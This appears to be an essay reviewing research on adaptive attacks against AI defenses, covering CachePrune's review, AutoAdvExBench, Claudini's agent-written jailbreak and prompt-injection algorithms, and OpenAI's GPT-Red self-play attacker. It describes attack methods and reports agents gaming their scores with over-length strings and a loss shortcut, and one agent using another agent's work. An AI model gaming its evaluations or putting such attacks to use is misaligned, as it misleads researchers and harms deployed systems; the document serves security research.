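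Public reviews of jailbreak and prompt-injection defenses could show whether reviewers insist on better attacks. One available set covers *CachePrune*, which Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) submitted to ACL's shared reviewing system in October 2025. *CachePrune* defends against prompt injection by switching off some of the internal values a model stores when it reads outside text, so that the model treats the text as information and not as instructions.

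One of the three reviewers complained that the paper mentioned adaptive attacks only in an appendix and did not examine in depth how an attacker might get around the defense. Wang and colleagues replied that getting around it would be difficult because it acts on the model's internal values and not on visible wording. They pointed to results with several types of injection and suggested that an attacker might have to tamper with the software. They ran new experiments in response to other criticisms, but not this one.

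Their argument was weak because the attacker's text determines those internal values. An attacker with white-box access can search for text that makes the values look harmless, and Derya and Sunar did much the same to JBShield. They also cite earlier work that defeated other defenses based on a model's internal activity.

The other two reviewers did not raise the issue. The area chair rated the paper as borderline for the conference and listed the main concerns as comparisons with other defenses, effects on reasoning and the small number of training samples, without mentioning adaptive attacks. The paper had been submitted under efficient methods for language processing, not security, which may help explain why only one reviewer asked how an attacker would respond.

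## Whether adaptive attacks can be automated

Many authors attack their own defenses too weakly, and reviewers often fail to notice. Automated adaptive attacks would help with both problems, but Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that such attacks "cannot be automated". They could have been denying that any of these is possible:

- a fixed attack that tests every defense properly
- a program that chooses and tunes known attacks to suit each defense
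- an AI agent that studies a defense and designs an attack on it

"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" says that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defenses the paper broke. This is a good argument against relying on a fixed attack, and AutoAttack's poor results on some defenses support it. But it doesn't rule out automation by a program or an agent, since either can use different strategies on different defenses.

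### Programs that tune known attacks

A year later, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, presented a program that does part of the work. They had noticed that experts build most adaptive attacks from the same parts: a search method with its settings, a loss, and changes that make the network easier to attack, such as removing a layer or applying BPDA. The program looks for a good combination:

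1. Run a standard attack on simplified copies of the defended network, and keep the copy whose adversarial images work best on the real one.
2. Try 64 combinations of search method, settings and loss on 100 images. Keep the best quarter, test those on twice as many images, and repeat until one is left.
3. Set aside the images that this attack has broken and search for another attack on the rest, up to a total of three.

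Yao and colleagues ran the program on 24 defenses, using one graphics card. For ten of them, it left robust accuracy between 3.0 and 50.8 points lower than AutoAttack did. On five leading adversarially trained models from RobustBench, it improved on AutoAttack by less than a tenth of a point, which suggests that their scores were already close to their true robust accuracy.

Three defenses allow a comparison with attacks that people designed:

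| Defense | AutoAttack | Program | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All with adversarial training | 5.40% | 2.31% | 0.16% |
| Turning a weakness into a strength | 6.25% | 3.07% | 0% |
| A detector by Stutz and colleagues | 77.64% | 26.87% | 31.6% |

The figures are the accuracy left after each attack. Croce and Hein measured 18.50% for k-Winners-Take-All under AutoAttack, probably on a different version. For the first row, Yao and colleagues had removed the technique that Tramèr and colleagues used from the program, so it had to find a different attack. For the third, they let the program combine eight attacks instead of three, and it did better than the detector's inventors.

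The program's results depend on how long it is allowed to run. When each attack had at most three seconds per image, the program reduced the accuracy of another version of k-Winners-Take-All only to 63.56%. With a 30-second limit, it reduced accuracy to 17.70%, but running the attack took 38 hours.

These results disprove the 2020 claim if it meant that no program could tailor known attacks to a defense. But Yao and colleagues wrote that finding truly new attacks was still "out of reach for fully automated techniques" and that experts would have to keep adding parts to the program.

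### Agents that attack published defenses

A language model can work with code that no one has prepared for it. When Carlini broke AI-Guardian in 2023, GPT-4 wrote all the attack code, sometimes turning vague instructions into a working program faster than he could have. But Carlini did the adaptation himself. He chose the target, saw why it was weak and planned each stage of the attack.

Carlini and colleagues built *AutoAdvExBench* in 2025 to test whether an agent could carry out an entire adaptive attack. They started from 612,495 preprints and used a simple classifier to pick out about 10,000 on adversarial machine learning. GPT-4o narrowed these to 1,652 that might propose defenses. The researchers made the final selection by hand and got the code for 46 papers working. These papers yielded 51 implementations, because some proposed several defenses and some defenses had more than one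 version. The researchers also added 24 exercises from a course on testing defenses. The exercises are published defenses rewritten to be as easy to analyze as possible.

The agent receives the defense's paper and code, a working copy of the model, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images. An attack succeeds if it reduces the model's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on the unaltered images.

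| Agent | Published | Exercises broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March 2025 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | July 2025 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | July 2025 | 87% | 37% |

The last two rows come from the version Carlini and colleagues presented at ICML. The gap between the columns shows that tidy exercises can be a very misleading measure of practical ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did almost as well as Opus 4 on the exercises but broke fewer than half as many real defenses.

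In the March tests, the agents had four tasks: run the defended model, make it differentiable, attack it with one gradient step, and extend that attack to PGD. Of the 51 real defenses, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 through the first task, 22 through the second, 13 through the third and 11 through the last. It failed on most of them because of programming problems, before any attack began. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that the old version lacks.

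The agents were even weaker at adapting an attack to a particular defense. When a defense had obfuscated gradients, Claude 3.7 Sonnet never found the right remedy. In one case, an agent replaced a missing gradient with the sum of the pixel values, which is useless for finding adversarial images. Most of Claude's successes therefore came from getting a standard attack to run on the complete defense. This was enough to defeat some published defenses, but it is far from what Tramèr and colleagues did by hand.

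The scoring rule makes the percentages hard to interpret. Even a perfect attacker could not score 100% if some of the defenses are partly robust. For example, the adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues correctly classifies about 87% of unaltered images and 44.04% under AutoAttack, so AutoAttack would just miss the threshold. The rule also doesn't account for what each paper claimed. Halving a model's accuracy does not refute a paper that claimed even less robustness.

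These scores are out of date, but no result for a 2026 model seems to be public. The project's online record of its runs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, stops at Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most attempts failed at the programming, and models have since become much better at it, so current agents would probably break many more of the defenses. Some of that gain might come from memory, since newer models are more likely to have seen published attacks on the same defenses during training. Such memory hardly mattered in 2025, because even giving an agent the paper that broke a defense did not help it much.

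### Claudini: agents that write attack algorithms

In *Claudini* (2026), agents improve the algorithms that search for attacks on language models. The gradient-based attack GCG has more than 30 descendants, all of which look for a short string that makes a model produce a chosen reply. The researchers gave an agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, a library of 33 such algorithms with their scores. The agent then repeatedly read the earlier results, wrote a new algorithm, tested it and decided what to try next. Every algorithm had the same amount of computation, so none could score higher just by running longer. The researchers later scored the algorithms on cases the agent had never seen.

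One experiment targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open model from OpenAI that judges whether messages are safe. The agent developed its algorithms on a single harmful request, and the researchers tested them on 40 others. The best existing algorithm succeeded 47.5% of the time, while the best algorithms from two separate agent runs succeeded 75% and 80% of the time. The existing algorithms had done better on the training request, so the agent's advantage was in generalizing to new requests.

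In the other experiment, the agent developed algorithms for making three small models produce random strings. The researchers then used these algorithms for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a larger model trained to resist it. In 50 new cases, the attack had to make the model output one particular word. The agent's best algorithm succeeded in every case, while the best existing algorithm succeeded in 82% after automatic tuning.

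*Claudini* presents this research loop as an automated form of adaptive attack, but the result on Meta-SecAlign is better described as an improved general-purpose attack, because the agent had not worked on that model, its defense or even prompt injection. The experiment on the safeguard model comes closer, because the agent worked on the target itself. Even there, it was lowering a score and had no written description of a defense to study for weak points.

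The agents relied heavily on earlier human work. On one of the small models, Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 with the full library (lower is better), but only 2.12 when it started with GCG alone, even though it could search the internet. Most of its progress came from combining published methods and tuning their settings. The few new ideas were mainly ways to continue when a search gets stuck. *Claudini* suggests that the setup may be part of the reason, since the agents had to run a complete attack to test any idea, whereas a person can check a small part of one.

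Recombination still worked well. The researchers had a standard tuning program try 100 settings for each of 25 existing algorithms, and the agent's sixth algorithm beat the best of these 2,500 results. Tramèr and colleagues had broken thirteen defenses using only known techniques, so an agent that only recombines such techniques could still be a useful attacker.

The agents also needed supervision. Late in one run, Claude began to game the score by using longer strings than the rules allowed and by starting each search from its previous best answer. Its training score improved, but its results on new cases did not. Within eight attempts, GPT-5.5 found a shortcut that lowered the loss without producing a better algorithm. In another run, GPT-5.5 looked at the work of a Claude agent on the same computers and tried to build on it, so the researchers restarted the run from an earlier point.

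### GPT-Red: an attacker trained by self-play

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained to attack other models, mainly by prompt injection. The attacker and several defending models learn at the same time through self-play. In each round, a defender gets an ordinary task, and the attacker can change one piece of the material the defender will read, such as an email or a search result. The attacker can test versions on the defender before submitting one. It earns a reward if the attack succeeds within the rules, and the defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its task. OpenAI used about as much computation for this training as for the corresponding stage of training its recent GPT-5 models.

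Training against several defenders makes the attacker adapt, whereas with only one it tended to settle on a narrow set of tricks. When an early version trained against nine models, the attacks it found for one often failed on the others, which suggests that it had learned to find each model's specific weaknesses. Self-play also produced a kind of attack that was new to OpenAI, in which the injected text imitates the target's reasoning. Another team discovered it independently at about the same time. The new attack is some evidence that automated attackers can now go beyond known techniques.

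OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (July 15, 2026) compares the model of that name with human red-teamers on a copy of a public prompt-injection contest. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while people succeeded in 13%. In the earlier *The Attacker Moves Second*, people did better than an automated search. Part of GPT-Red's lead may come from being able to test attacks on the target first. GPT-5.5, which had no special training for this task, roughly matched people when it had to write a single attack and did much better when it could query the target. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would miss.

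OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. It reports that only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, which a user types into the chat, succeed against the version called GPT-5.6 Sol. This is weak evidence of robustness to other attackers, as similar figures were for early image classifiers tested on the attack used in their training. Wallace and colleagues also ran harder tests, using kinds of indirect injection they had kept out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of these, depending on the test set, though scoring errors account for some of the failures.

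Outsiders can check little of this. OpenAI has not released GPT-Red, so that criminals cannot use it, and compared it with human attackers on an internal copy of the contest. Other researchers can read the sample attacks in the paper and attack GPT-5.6 with their own methods, but they cannot run GPT-Red on their own defenses or repeat the comparison. OpenAI is also the only source for GPT-Red's success against a live system, which is more convincing than a score on an internal test. After practicing in a simulation, GPT-Red got an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office to cut a price to $0.50, order an expensive item and offer it at the same price, and cancel another customer's order.

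### Should automated attacks be a minimum bar?

*Claudini* proposes that any new defense should have to withstand attacks from automated research, and that its robustness claims are not credible if it doesn't. The *Claudini* algorithms and test code are public, unlike those of GPT-Red, so others could apply this rule.

One argument for automation is its low cost. The agents in the first version of *AutoAdvExBench* cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, whereas Carlini and three colleagues needed two months for thirteen defenses. Attacks on large language models are more expensive, but not prohibitively so. *Claudini* allowed 10^18 arithmetic operations for each attack on Meta-SecAlign-70B. A processor that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second would need about 42 minutes for one attack and 35 hours for all 50.

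A more important advantage is that a reviewer or a conference could run the agent, so the test does not depend on the authors' goodwill. Others could also repeat the test later, though only approximately, because the two *Claudini* runs on the safeguard model produced very different algorithms of similar strength, and companies eventually withdraw the models that such agents rely on.

Unequal access is a fair objection to some versions of the rule. If a credible test required something like GPT-Red, only a few companies could run it, and they would be judging their own products. Far more groups could use the *Claudini* approach, which also works with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model. Kimi K2.6 did about as well as Opus 4.6 in developing algorithms, and better against the smaller version of Meta-SecAlign, with a success rate of 92% compared with 84%.

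Once a particular agent becomes the standard test, authors will tune their defenses until that agent can't break them, perhaps without intending to, as can happen with AutoAttack. Changing the agent regularly or using several would help. In the benchmark by Jain and colleagues, three attacking models together found up to 2.4 times as many successful attacks as the best of them found alone.

That result also shows how little it means when one agent fails. Suppose again that 10% of proposed defenses are robust. The combined agents of July 2025 failed to break 63% of the real defenses in *AutoAdvExBench*. If those include all the robust ones, the chance that an unbroken defense is robust is

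$$\frac{0.10}{0.63}\approx 16\%$$

which is barely better than the 10% before the test. A stronger agent would raise this figure, but authors and reviewers would have to know how strong it is against defenses of the same kind. Lowering a loss, for instance, is a poor way to look for harmful actions that a defense like CaMeL permits.

The rule would also have to set the number of attempts an attacker gets. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic runs campaigns of 200 attempts and reports success rates over many attempts, while OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gave the rate for a single attempt. The number matters because the attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding work succeeded about seven times as often within ten attempts as within one.

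*Claudini* argues that its algorithms have little potential for misuse because they need the target's gradients, and that secrecy mainly helps attackers who would find the weaknesses anyway. This is reasonable for research defenses, which few people use, but less reassuring for open-weight models, because anyone can compute their gradients and attacks developed on them sometimes work on closed models too. A conference could reduce the risk by running the agent itself and, for defenses already in use, publishing only the results.

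If a conference adopted the rule, it could safely reject a robustness claim on the basis of a successful attack, provided someone used a separate program to check that the agent had stayed within the threat model. It should not accept a defense just because the agent failed to break it. Authors would still have to explain why the attack failed, and someone who understands the defense would still have to try to break it.
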